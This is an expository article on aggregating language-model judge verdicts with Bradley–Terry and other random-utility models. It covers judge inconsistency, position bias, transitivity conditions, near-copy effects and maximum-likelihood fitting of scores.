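# Random-utility and Bradley–Terry models for aggregating noisy language-model judge verdicts

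## Language-model judges, their verdicts and the Bradley–Terry score

An LLM judge is a large language model that compares or grades the outputs of language models. Usually the judge receives a user's question and two responses, and gives a verdict that the first is better, the second is better, or the two tie. Because human raters are slow and expensive, AI developers collect thousands of verdicts from LLM judges and use them to rank models on leaderboards and to train new models. Ranking and training both require numerical scores, but a verdict only compares two responses.

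The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn choices into numerical scores. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It gives each contestant a latent score, which is not directly observed, and uses the difference between two scores to calculate how often one contestant beats the other. The contestants can be sports teams or wines, but with LLM judges they are language models or single responses.

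The same judge, though, will sometimes pick different winners when given the same two responses. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this by treating inconsistent verdicts as a sign that the two responses have similar scores. But verdicts may also depend on things that no single score can represent. When can we treat unstable verdicts as noise around one score, and what do a ranking and a training reward mean when we can't?

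### One judgment

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete example of a language model judging two responses. An early version of GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. The question and responses were placed in a template with fixed instructions for GPT-4. These were to be impartial, ignore the order of the responses, consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a code for the first response, the second or a tie.

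When GPT-4 compared responses from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna with GPT-3.5's first, it called GPT-3.5's more detailed, cited its advice on dress and language, and chose it. The researchers then swapped the order of the responses without changing their text. This time GPT-4 said Vicuna's was more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact, and chose that one. Either explanation would seem sensible to someone who read only one of them.

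A verdict depends on more than the two responses being compared. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, treats a judgment as a random function of the question, the two responses, the template and the judge's settings, including the model, the temperature and the display order (which response the judge sees first).

Protocols also differ. Zheng and colleagues also had judges grade single responses from 1 to 10, or compare responses against a supplied reference answer. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), the judge in Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, first writes its own reference answer. Some researchers ask for every verdict twice, once in each display order. If the two verdicts disagree, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, whereas the protocol in *Rehearse* (2026) records nothing. A "tie" in a dataset can therefore mean that the judge rated the two responses equal or that its two verdicts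 disagreed, and anyone fitting a model to the data needs to know which.

### Why verdicts vary

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word fragment from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of responses, chosen to be close in quality, 50 times per pair at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict for their pair. Disagreement was very uneven across pairs. The median pair had only 4% or 6% dissenting trials, depending on the judge, while eight of the 29 had more than 20%. Yagubyan also shuffled the display order from trial to trial, so these figures reflect the effects of both sampling and order.

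Temperature zero should remove the random draws, and in practice it removes most of them. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four Google and Anthropic judges at temperature zero, ten times on every comparison, with the display order fixed. The chance that two runs disagreed went from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences that depend on how servers batch requests, but did not isolate the cause. (These percentages are not on Yagubyan's scale. If a judge picks the same response in 90% of runs, Yagubyan's measure is 10%, while two runs disagree 18% of the time.)

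Lowering the temperature also doesn't reduce some kinds of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an instability score for a small Qwen judge at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder of two question sets, the score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379, so random sampling wasn't the main cause of the instability. Display order is one possible cause, given the etiquette case.

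Verdicts also depend on the template and the choice of judge. When Yagubyan reworded the template without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested, though the test covered only ten questions. The two judges reached the same majority verdict 76% of the time. Ayyagari found that rankings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet judges on Arena-Hard put roughly 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders. Some of that disagreement may have arisen because a length limit cut off some answers.

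Rerunning a judge averages out sampling variation, and showing both display orders equally often balances the effect of order. More reruns give a more precise estimate of how often that judge picks a given response under that template, but they don't remove the influence of the judge or the template. It is therefore fair to call the variation that reruns average away "noise", but questionable to use the word for the other sources.

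The judge noise that averages away over reruns matters less for leaderboards than the flip rates suggest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Ayyagari got the same top one, top three and top five models in all ten runs. The limited number of test questions was a bigger problem than rerun variation. On the Arena-Hard ranking, it alone left six of the nine neighbouring pairs statistically unresolved, while rerun variation alone left three.

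### Votes from people, verdicts from models

Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard in this field, ranks models by human votes rather than the verdicts of LLM judges. It opened in spring 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one answer, the other, a tie or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site had collected over 3 million votes by May 2025 (LMArena, *Leaderboard Policy*, 2025). It uses them to compute a Bradley–Terry rating, counting only votes cast before it reveals the models' names (Arena, *FAQ*). This section uses "vote" for a person's choice and "verdict" for a model's, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

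Human judges also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a good argument for collecting comparisons instead of grades, at least from people.

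Automatic leaderboards replace human visitors with an LLM judge. Arena-Hard is easy to confuse with Arena because it takes prompts from Arena's users, but in Arena-Hard a model gives every verdict.

| | Prompts | What gets judged | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors' own | Two anonymous models | People |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | One response, graded 1–10, or two compared | LLM judge |
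| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Each model against GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 from Arena users | Each model against an early GPT-4 | LLM judge |
| UltraFeedback (training data) | 63,967 | Four responses, rated 1–5 on four aspects | GPT-4 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed baseline, which requires fewer comparisons than testing every pair. The judge never directly compares two ranked models, so their order depends on the assumption that whichever does better against the baseline would also win head to head. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the baseline and got a different ranking.

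Researchers also use judge verdicts for training, and they call preference labels from a model "AI feedback". *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a widely used dataset, had GPT-4 rate four responses to each prompt together, and the ratings yielded about 340,000 pairs of a better and a worse response. Such pairs can be used to train a reward model, a network that gives any response to a prompt a single number, and a chatbot can then be trained to earn high numbers. If the better response in each pair is the one with the higher average rating, the pairs for one prompt can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the averages put the responses in order, whereas direct verdicts on the same responses could form one.

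More recent pipelines rate fresh responses from the model being trained. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o or another model rate several such responses plus one from a stronger model, kept only pairs with a large enough gap in ratings, and updated the model on those. In their main runs GPT-4o also judged the final benchmark, so any bias in its judgments could affect both training and evaluation. They note that the standard methods for training on preferences, with or without a separate reward model, assume a Bradley–Terry score for each response.

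### The Bradley–Terry equation

Bradley–Terry scores are calculated from choice rates. The choice rate $p_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons between A and B that A wins, leaving ties aside for now. The odds that A wins are $p_{AB}/(1-p_{AB})$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, rates above 50% have positive log-odds, and a rate of 100% has infinite log-odds.

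The Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds equal to a difference of latent scores:

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = u_A - u_B, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

The function on the right is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The same equation follows if each option's score receives a random disturbance from a particular distribution at every comparison and the option with the higher total wins. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the zero point is commonly fixed either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one contestant's score to zero.

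Suppose A's score is 2, B's is 1 and C's is 0. The gap of 1 between A and B gives A odds of $e \approx 2.72$ to 1 of beating B, a win rate of 73%. B beats C at the same rate. The gap between A and C is 2, so the odds are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ to 1 and A should beat C 88% of the time. Log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so odds multiply, which is called the product rule.

Given the first two rates, the product rule allows exactly one value for the third. If A beats C only 75% of the time, and enough comparisons establish all three rates, no choice of scores reproduces them, even though the rates still put the contestants in the order A, B, C. A cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, is a more basic failure because the rates don't even give a consistent order. With 20 contestants, the model describes the choice rates for all 190 pairs with 19 free numbers.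 This lets it predict rates for pairs that nobody has compared, and it also means that real data can contradict the model in many ways.

Leaderboards usually scale scores so that a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, as in chess ratings. One unit of $u$ is then about 174 points. In a sample ranking that LMArena published with its open-source code, *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 has 1079 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1061. On the 400-point scale, this 18-point gap predicts that o3 wins about 53% of decisive votes.

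### A score per model and a score per response

On a leaderboard, "A" and "B" are models, and each has one score for all prompts. In a reward model, they are responses to the same prompt, and each score depends on both the prompt and the response. Fang and colleagues treat these as two uses of the same equation. The equation can hold for one use and fail for the other.

Repeated verdicts on one pair of responses and verdicts pooled over many prompts vary for different reasons. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same two responses, its choice rate for them is 0% or 100%, and the log-odds are infinite. Over 500 prompts, though, one model may beat another on 60%, which gives a score gap of 0.4. That gap reflects how much the two models' relative performance varies across prompts, not inconsistency in the judge. Real judges come fairly close to this consistency. In Ayyagari's data,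 Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. If the typical score gap between two responses were 1, only about 4% of comparisons would be unanimous.

Pooling can also create a cycle. Suppose the steady judge ranks the responses of models A, B and C in that order on one prompt, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. For each prompt alone, we can assign scores that reproduce the judge's ranking. But over the three prompts, A beats B twice, B beats C twice and C beats A twice, and no assignment of one score to each model can reproduce all three of these majorities.

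Verdicts can also form a cycle on every prompt and still give pooled win rates that are consistent with Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on half of the prompts, and all three results are reversed on the other half. The pooled rates are then all 50%, and equal scores for the three models fit them exactly.

Xu and colleagues' results look more like this second case. They calculated choice rates on each instruction from the probabilities that GPT-4 Turbo assigned to its possible verdicts, averaged over both display orders. In four sets of three models, the judge's choices fit no ranking of the three models on 4% to 8.5% of instructions. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23%. Yet when they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's choice rates over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. There were still milder violations, in which the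 choice rates fit a ranking but break the product rule.

Chiang and colleagues define Arena's scores as the set of model scores that best predicts the votes, whether or not the Bradley–Terry equation is true. That may be enough for a leaderboard, which only has to summarise the votes. But a reward model has to score individual responses correctly, and a leaderboard's good fit is weak evidence that a reward model will do so.

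## What random-utility models assume, from strict to loose

The Bradley–Terry equation predicts how often A beats B, but it doesn't explain why a judge would pick A on one occasion and B on the next. A random-utility model explains this by assuming that every option gets a randomly drawn utility on each occasion and that the judge picks the option with the highest one. One kind of draw produces the Bradley–Terry equation. Other kinds put looser limits on the win rates, and the loosest allow some cycles. Verdicts that contradict Bradley–Terry may therefore still fit another random-utility model.

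### Scores plus noise

Random-utility models come from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) wanted to place things like handwriting samples on a scale of excellence using only people's judgments of which of two samples was better. The same person often gave different answers about the same pair, so Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that people pick whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

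In modern notation, option A has utility $U_A = u_A + \varepsilon_A$, where $u_A$ is its latent score and $\varepsilon_A$ is noise. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. If the noise terms of A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho_{AB}$, then

$$p_{AB} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho_{AB}\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms.

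This formula has too many unknowns to be usable. If every pair has its own correlation, each observed win rate adds a new unknown. Thurstone therefore listed five versions with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all options have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and the noise terms are uncorrelated. The formula then reduces to the probit form, $p_{AB} = \Phi\big((u_A-u_B)/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$.

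To get Bradley–Terry, we only need to change the shape of the noise. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Give A and B independent Gumbel noise and write $d$ for the gap $u_A-u_B$. If A's noise happens to be $x$, A wins whenever B's noise is below $x+d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-x}e^{-d})$. Averaging over all values of $x$, and then substituting $t=e^{-x}$, gives

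$$p_{AB}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})\,\exp(-e^{-x}e^{-d})\,dx=\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The choice between normal and Gumbel noise makes little difference except for lopsided pairs. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, Case V predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 88%. If both rates are 90%, C should win about 12 of 1,000 comparisons with A under Bradley–Terry and about 5 under Case V.

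### Luce's axiom

Bradley and Terry's 1952 model covered pairs. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same equation from a principle for menus of any size. Luce's choice axiom is that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. The probability of choosing A from a menu is then $e^{u_A}$ divided by the sum of $e^{u}$ over everything on the menu. Independent Gumbel noise gives the same formula, which the economist Daniel McFadden used to build a statistical method for analysing real-world choices (*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, 1972, published in 1974).

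The axiom implies the product rule. When a judge chooses from a menu of A, B and C, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, because B's share cancels out. Under the axiom, removing an option never changes the odds between the others, so the same rule must hold when the three pairs are judged separately. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call the product rule "the pairwise face of Luce's choice axiom". But a judge could satisfy the product rule in pairwise comparisons and still violate the axiom when it sees three responses at once. Arena shows only two responses at a time, so its votes can test the product rule but not the full axiom.

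### How far the third rate can move

If we know how often A beats B and how often B beats C, and both rates are above 50%, the product rule determines how often A beats C. Looser conditions only give a minimum for that third rate.

| Condition | A beats C, if the known rates are 90% and 70% | A beats C, if they are 60% and 55% | Noise that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | exactly 95.5% | exactly 64.7% | Independent Gumbel, equal spread |
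| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 90% | at least 60% | Independent and identically distributed, any shape |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | at least 55% | Jointly normal, any spreads and correlations |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% | Jointly normal, any spreads and correlations |
| Triangle inequality | at least 60% | at least 15% | Any, if exact ties never occur |

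Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the win rate depends only on the score gap and increases with it. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, the scores are in the order A, B, C. The gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Independent and identically distributed noise always produces such a win rate, whatever the shape of its distribution.

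The reverse isn't true, because win rates can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even when score gaps alone can't explain them. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C and C beats D 60%, A beats C 75%, B beats D 80%, and A beats D 90%. Every set of three options satisfies the condition. If a larger score gap always meant a higher win rate, the gap between A and B would be larger than the gap between C and D, since 70% is more than 60%. Adding the gap between B and C to both would put A further above C than B is above D. But A beats C less often than B beats D, a contradiction that checking options three at a time would miss.

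Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even if each option has a single score, as long as some options are noisier than others. Let A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and B but 10 for C. C might be an experimental poem that the judge rates very high on one run and very low on the next. A almost always beats B, but B beats C only 52% of the time, and A beats C only 54% of the time. The scores still rank the options correctly, but a Bradley–Terry model can't represent C's extra noise.

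With jointly normal noise, the option with the higher score wins more than half the time, because the difference between the two utilities is itself normal and its median equals its mean. Weak stochastic transitivity follows (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*). The slightly stronger moderate condition also holds: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. The win rate rises with the score gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise difference. Going from A to C, the score gaps add up, while the standard deviation is at most the sum of the other two, so the ratio for A and C can't fall below the smaller of the other two ratios.

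In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study a broader family of models in which the win rate depends on both a score gap and how different the two options are. They point out that models with strong transitivity ignore how different the options are. Their family overlaps with random-utility models, but neither contains the other.

Normality matters because independent noise with different shapes can produce a cycle. Let A's utility be 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, all drawn independently. Each option has an average utility of 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. This is the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, which Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used in *Predictably intransitive preferences* to design lotteries over which people's choices might cycle.

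### Cycles that fit a random-utility model

The most general random-utility model allows any joint distribution of utilities, as long as exact ties never occur. A judge's choice depends only on which utility is higher, so only the ranking of the utilities in each draw matters. The probability that A beats B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Conversely, we can turn probabilities for rankings into random utilities by drawing a ranking and scoring the options by position, such as 3, 2 and 1 for three options. Random utilities and distributions over rankings are therefore the same model. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) was among the first papers to study it.

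An LLM judge might apply one randomly chosen criterion per run. Accuracy ranks three responses ABC, brevity ranks them BCA, and level of detail ranks them CAB, the same rankings as in the earlier three-prompt example. If the criteria are equally likely, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Fixed scores for the responses can't reproduce this cycle, with or without normally distributed noise, even though the judge ranks the responses consistently on every run. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same point with an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places but teaches in a different building each day. The student sees only the choices and wrongly concludes that the adviser's preferences are irrational.

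There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Take any single ranking of A, B and C and consider three statements: A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. They can't all be true, and they can't all be false, so either one or two of them are true. Averaging over any distribution of rankings gives the triangle inequality:

$$1 \;\le\; p_{AB}+p_{BC}+p_{CA} \;\le\; 2.$$

The cycle above reaches the upper limit exactly, since three times 2/3 is 2. If every rate in a cycle of three were 90%, the sum would be 2.7, and no random-utility model could fit. A judge could not produce those rates by switching between consistent rankings, however often it used each one.

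Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The cycle at 2/3 satisfies the triangle inequality but not weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a second adviser who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70%. The majority choices fit the order A, B, C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The triangle inequality fails because, if A is below B in 10% of rankings and B is below C in 10%, A can be below C in at most 20%, so A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time.

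Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which side of 50% each rate falls, while the triangle inequality depends on the size of the rates. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) had 20 language models choose between gambles and checked both conditions in 30 setups per model. Between temperature 0.2 and 2.0, the average number of setups that fit a distribution over rankings rose from 25.2 to 28.1, while the number that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity hardly changed. They write that the increase is probably due to higher temperatures pushing all the probabilities towards 50%, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models' preferences became more coherent.

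For up to five options, a set of win rates fits some distribution over rankings exactly when the win rates among every three options satisfy the triangle inequality. With six or more options, further inequalities apply. Win rates around a cycle can be much higher when the cycle is longer. If a judge ranks ten models in order around a ring, starting from a model chosen uniformly at random, each model beats the next one 90% of the time, including the last against the first. Random utility therefore allows a 90% cycle among ten models, although it rules one out among three.

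People's choices mostly stay within these limits. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets of choices collected from groups of people. Twelve fell outside the limits, only four of them by a statistically significant margin. However, some of the original studies let participants change earlier answers, which makes the significance tests less reliable.

Even a clear violation doesn't prove that a judge lacks consistent rankings. Suppose a judge always ranks three responses in the order A, B, C but reports the wrong winner in 5% of comparisons between A and B, 5% of those between B and C, and 40% of those between A and C. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.3, even though the ranking never changes. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues for this reason that tests of weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality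 can lead to false conclusions when preferences vary and people also make random errors. The problem only arises if the error rate differs between pairs. If the rate is the same for every pair, the win rates are the same as if the judge reversed its ranking in that share of runs, which still gives a distribution over rankings.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Some papers on language models use the term "random-utility model" more narrowly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) defines it as one latent score per item plus independent, identically distributed noise, and says that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true under this definition but false under the broader one that is standard in economics and mathematical psychology, as the cycle at 2/3 shows.

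The definition affects what we can conclude from a failed test. If a language model's choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, that rules out a single score with identical, independent noise, but not a single score with unequal noise (as in the example of the erratic poem) or random utility in the broad sense.

The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random-utility model in the broad sense. In their model, each choice comes from one of several Bradley–Terry score lists picked at random, and some choices are coin flips. Each list defines a distribution over rankings, and a coin flip is equivalent to making all rankings equally likely, so the mixture is also a distribution over rankings. However many score lists it contains, it can reproduce a three-way cycle in which each option beats the next 2/3 of the time, but not one in which each wins 90% of the time.

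### Near-copies

Correlated noise matters most when two options are almost the same. Suppose response A′ is response A with a mistake corrected. If a judge rates A's general approach unusually highly on some run, it will rate A′ unusually highly too. Most of the noise then cancels when the judge compares the two, and the correction determines the verdict. The noise doesn't cancel when the judge compares either of them with a response B that takes a different approach.

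If all options have the same noise spread $\sigma$, Thurstone's formula becomes

$$p_{AB}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{AB})}}\right).$$

As the correlation $\rho_{AB}$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and even a tiny gap in scores produces a nearly unanimous verdict. With a gap of half a standard deviation, the better option wins 64% of the time if the correlation is 0, 69% if it is 0.5, and 87% if it is 0.9. Bakshi and colleagues express this effect by multiplying the score gap by a factor they call decisiveness. Compared with pairs whose correlation is $\rho_0$, a pair with correlation $\rho_{AB}$ behaves as if its gap were $\sqrt{(1-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_{AB})}$ times as large.

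This breaks the product rule. Suppose A and B have equal scores and A′ has a score half a standard deviation higher. A and A′ have a correlation of 0.9, and neither is correlated with B. A and B each win half their comparisons with each other, and A′ beats B 64% of the time. From these rates, the product rule predicts that A′ also beats A 64% of the time, but the true figure is 87%. Raising the score of A′ to fix this would make it beat B too often. Strong stochastic transitivity also fails, because it requires A′ to beat B at least 87% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, and the ranking is unchanged.

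If every pair had the same correlation, the model would still fit, because all score gaps would stretch by the same factor. Thurstone's example of positive correlation was a judge whose generous mood improves their opinion of both handwriting samples, and such a mood could affect all pairs equally. Near-copies cause misfit because they share more noise with each other than with everything else. Bakshi and colleagues report the predicted pattern in Arena votes between versions of the same model. Since win rates alone can't determine a separate correlation for every pair, they tied the multiplier to known facts, such as which company made each model.

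Luce's axiom also makes implausible predictions when larger menus contain near-copies. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with a red bus and a blue bus. In Rodríguez's version, the third option is a train. Suppose half of all travellers take the train and a quarter take each bus. If the blue bus stops running, we would expect its passengers to take the red one, leaving the train's share at half. But Luce's axiom keeps the odds of train over red bus at two to one, so it predicts that the train's share rises to two thirds.

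Economists handle this with a model called the nested logit, which puts similar options in a group, or nest. Each nest has a dissimilarity parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When a judge compares two options from the same nest,

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\lambda}},$$

so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 doubles the effective score gap, and a rate of 62% becomes 73%. With $\lambda=1$ the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. On the three-way menu, if the train and both buses have equal scores, the train's share is $1/(1+2^\lambda)$. That is a third when $\lambda=1$, 41% when it is 0.5, and close to half when it is near zero.

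The nested logit therefore predicts that verdicts between near-copies will be unusually decisive, and that near-copies in a larger set of responses will take votes mainly from each other. Pairwise verdicts can test only the first prediction. Testing the second requires showing the judge three or more responses at once.

### When display order is part of the choice

Every condition so far has assumed that A beats B at a single rate, but display order can change that rate. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge has a 90% chance of picking whichever response comes first. A then beats B in 90% of comparisons when A comes first and in 10% when B does.

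No random-utility model over the responses alone can produce both rates. Such a model assigns a single probability to the rankings with A above B, regardless of the order in which the responses are shown. A's win rate when shown first and B's win rate when shown first must therefore add up to 100%, but here they add up to 180%. Loosening the assumptions about the noise can't help, because this constraint holds for any distribution over rankings.

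Worse, the effect can look like a cycle. If three responses are equally good but A is always shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the same judge will produce three rates of 90%, which sum to 2.7, even though it has no preference among the responses. If each pair is shown in both orders equally often, all three rates are 50%. Song and colleagues average over both orders before they test for transitivity.

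Position effects can produce cycles even when the display order is fixed. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the responses always appear in alphabetical order, and being first adds 1.5 to a response's log-odds. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 62% of the time. This happens even though every response has a single score and the position effect is constant. Chawla and colleagues still found violations when they repeated their test within fixed display orders, but the repeat can't rule out position effects as a cause.

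The other approach treats the slot as part of the option, so that "A shown first" and "A shown second" each have a utility. In the simplest version, being shown first adds the same amount $b$ to every response's utility, and the log-odds that A wins from the first slot are $u_A-u_B+b$. Bakshi and colleagues include such a slot term in a model they fit to the verdicts of four LLM judges. The product rule still holds in a modified form, in which the three log-odds for the response shown first add up to $3b$ instead of zero if A appears before B, B before C, and C before A. The total must be the same when all three display orders are reversed, so unequal totals would still indicate misfit.

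If the slot can affect each response differently, each option is a response in a particular slot, and the model becomes much more permissive. A judge never compares two responses in the same slot, so no three options are all compared with one another, and the triangle inequality no longer applies directly. Three responses give six options, and the six possible comparisons connect them in a ring. A single ranking can agree with at most five of the six links, so the model allows a cycle in which each response beats the next up to 83% of the time in both display orders, compared with 67% when the options are responses alone. A judge with a real 80% cycle would therefore fail the test with responses alone as the options but pass it with responses in slots.

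Adding more context to the definition of an option loosens the model further. If "A shown first against B" and "A shown first against C" counted as different options, each pair would have its own free utilities, and the model would fit any set of verdicts but predict nothing about pairs the judge had not yet compared.

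## Fitting scores to verdicts from one judge or several

The equations so far use scores to predict how often each response wins. In practice, we have the verdicts and need to find the scores, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

### From win counts to scores

Suppose a judge gives 15 verdicts on each pair of three responses. A beats B 11 times, B beats C 11 times, and A beats C 11 times. That gives A 22 wins in total, B 15 and C 8. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $n_{ij}$ for the number of times the judge compared them. If the verdicts are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is

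$$\ell(u)=\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\ln p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that $i$ beats $j$.

Raising A's score makes its wins more probable and its losses less probable. In the derivative, each win over $j$ contributes $1-p_{Aj}$ and each loss contributes $-p_{Aj}$, and these add up to A's actual wins minus its expected wins. At the maximum the difference is zero for every item:

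$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

So the fitted scores are those at which every response's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Zermelo's 1929 paper already contained a way to solve these equations. It uses strengths $\gamma_i=e^{u_i}$ instead of scores and repeats the update

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}.$$

If all strengths start at 1, each denominator is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15, so the first round gives A 22/15, B 15/15 and C 8/15. A is now 2.75 times as strong as C. After the second, third and fourth rounds, the ratio is 3.50, 3.76 and 3.88, and it settles at 4, with B at twice C's strength. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 do satisfy the equations:

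| | Observed wins | Wins expected at strengths 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 11 of 15 | 10 |
| B over C | 11 of 15 | 10 |
| A over C | 11 of 15 | 12 |
| Total for A, B, C | 22, 15, 8 | 22, 15, 8 |

The logarithms of the strengths are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. We could equally report 0.69, 0 and −0.69, because only the gaps matter.

The totals match exactly, but the individual pairs don't, and no choice of scores would make them all match. Once we know how often the judge compared each pair, the fit depends only on the total wins. Suppose A had beaten B 15 times out of 15, B had beaten C 15 out of 15, and C had beaten A 8 out of 15. These verdicts form a cycle, but the totals are still 22, 15 and 8, so the fitted scores are the same. We therefore can't tell the two judges apart from the scores alone, and how to interpret the scores in the second case is a separate question from how to compute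 them.

Zermelo's update can be slow, and Fang and colleagues describe a rearrangement, published by Newman in 2023, that usually converges much faster. On the table above, it brings the ratio of A to C to 3.52 after one round and 4.07 after two. It has to update the items one at a time, because updating them all at once can make it diverge when nearly all comparisons are between two groups rather than within them. Many programs instead use logistic regression, with one row per verdict that has +1 for one response and −1 for the other. The Elo system used in chess takes one small step up the same likelihood after each game, so its ratings, unlike the maximum-likelihood scores, depend on the order of the results.

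If every comparison involves the same baseline, as in AlpacaEval, fitting requires no iteration because each model's score is the log-odds of its win rate against the baseline.

### When the scores run to infinity

A response that wins every comparison has no finite maximum-likelihood score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. Likewise, if A and B each sometimes beat the other but neither ever loses to C or D, the fit raises both their scores without limit. Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist, and are unique up to the choice of zero point, exactly when, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

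Leaderboards with thousands of votes per model usually meet this condition. Scores for single responses often don't, because judges are so consistent on a given pair. Responses to different prompts are also never compared, so no chain of comparisons links them. Fang and colleagues point out that the missing chain is harmless for a reward model, which computes all its scores with one shared function instead of estimating each separately.

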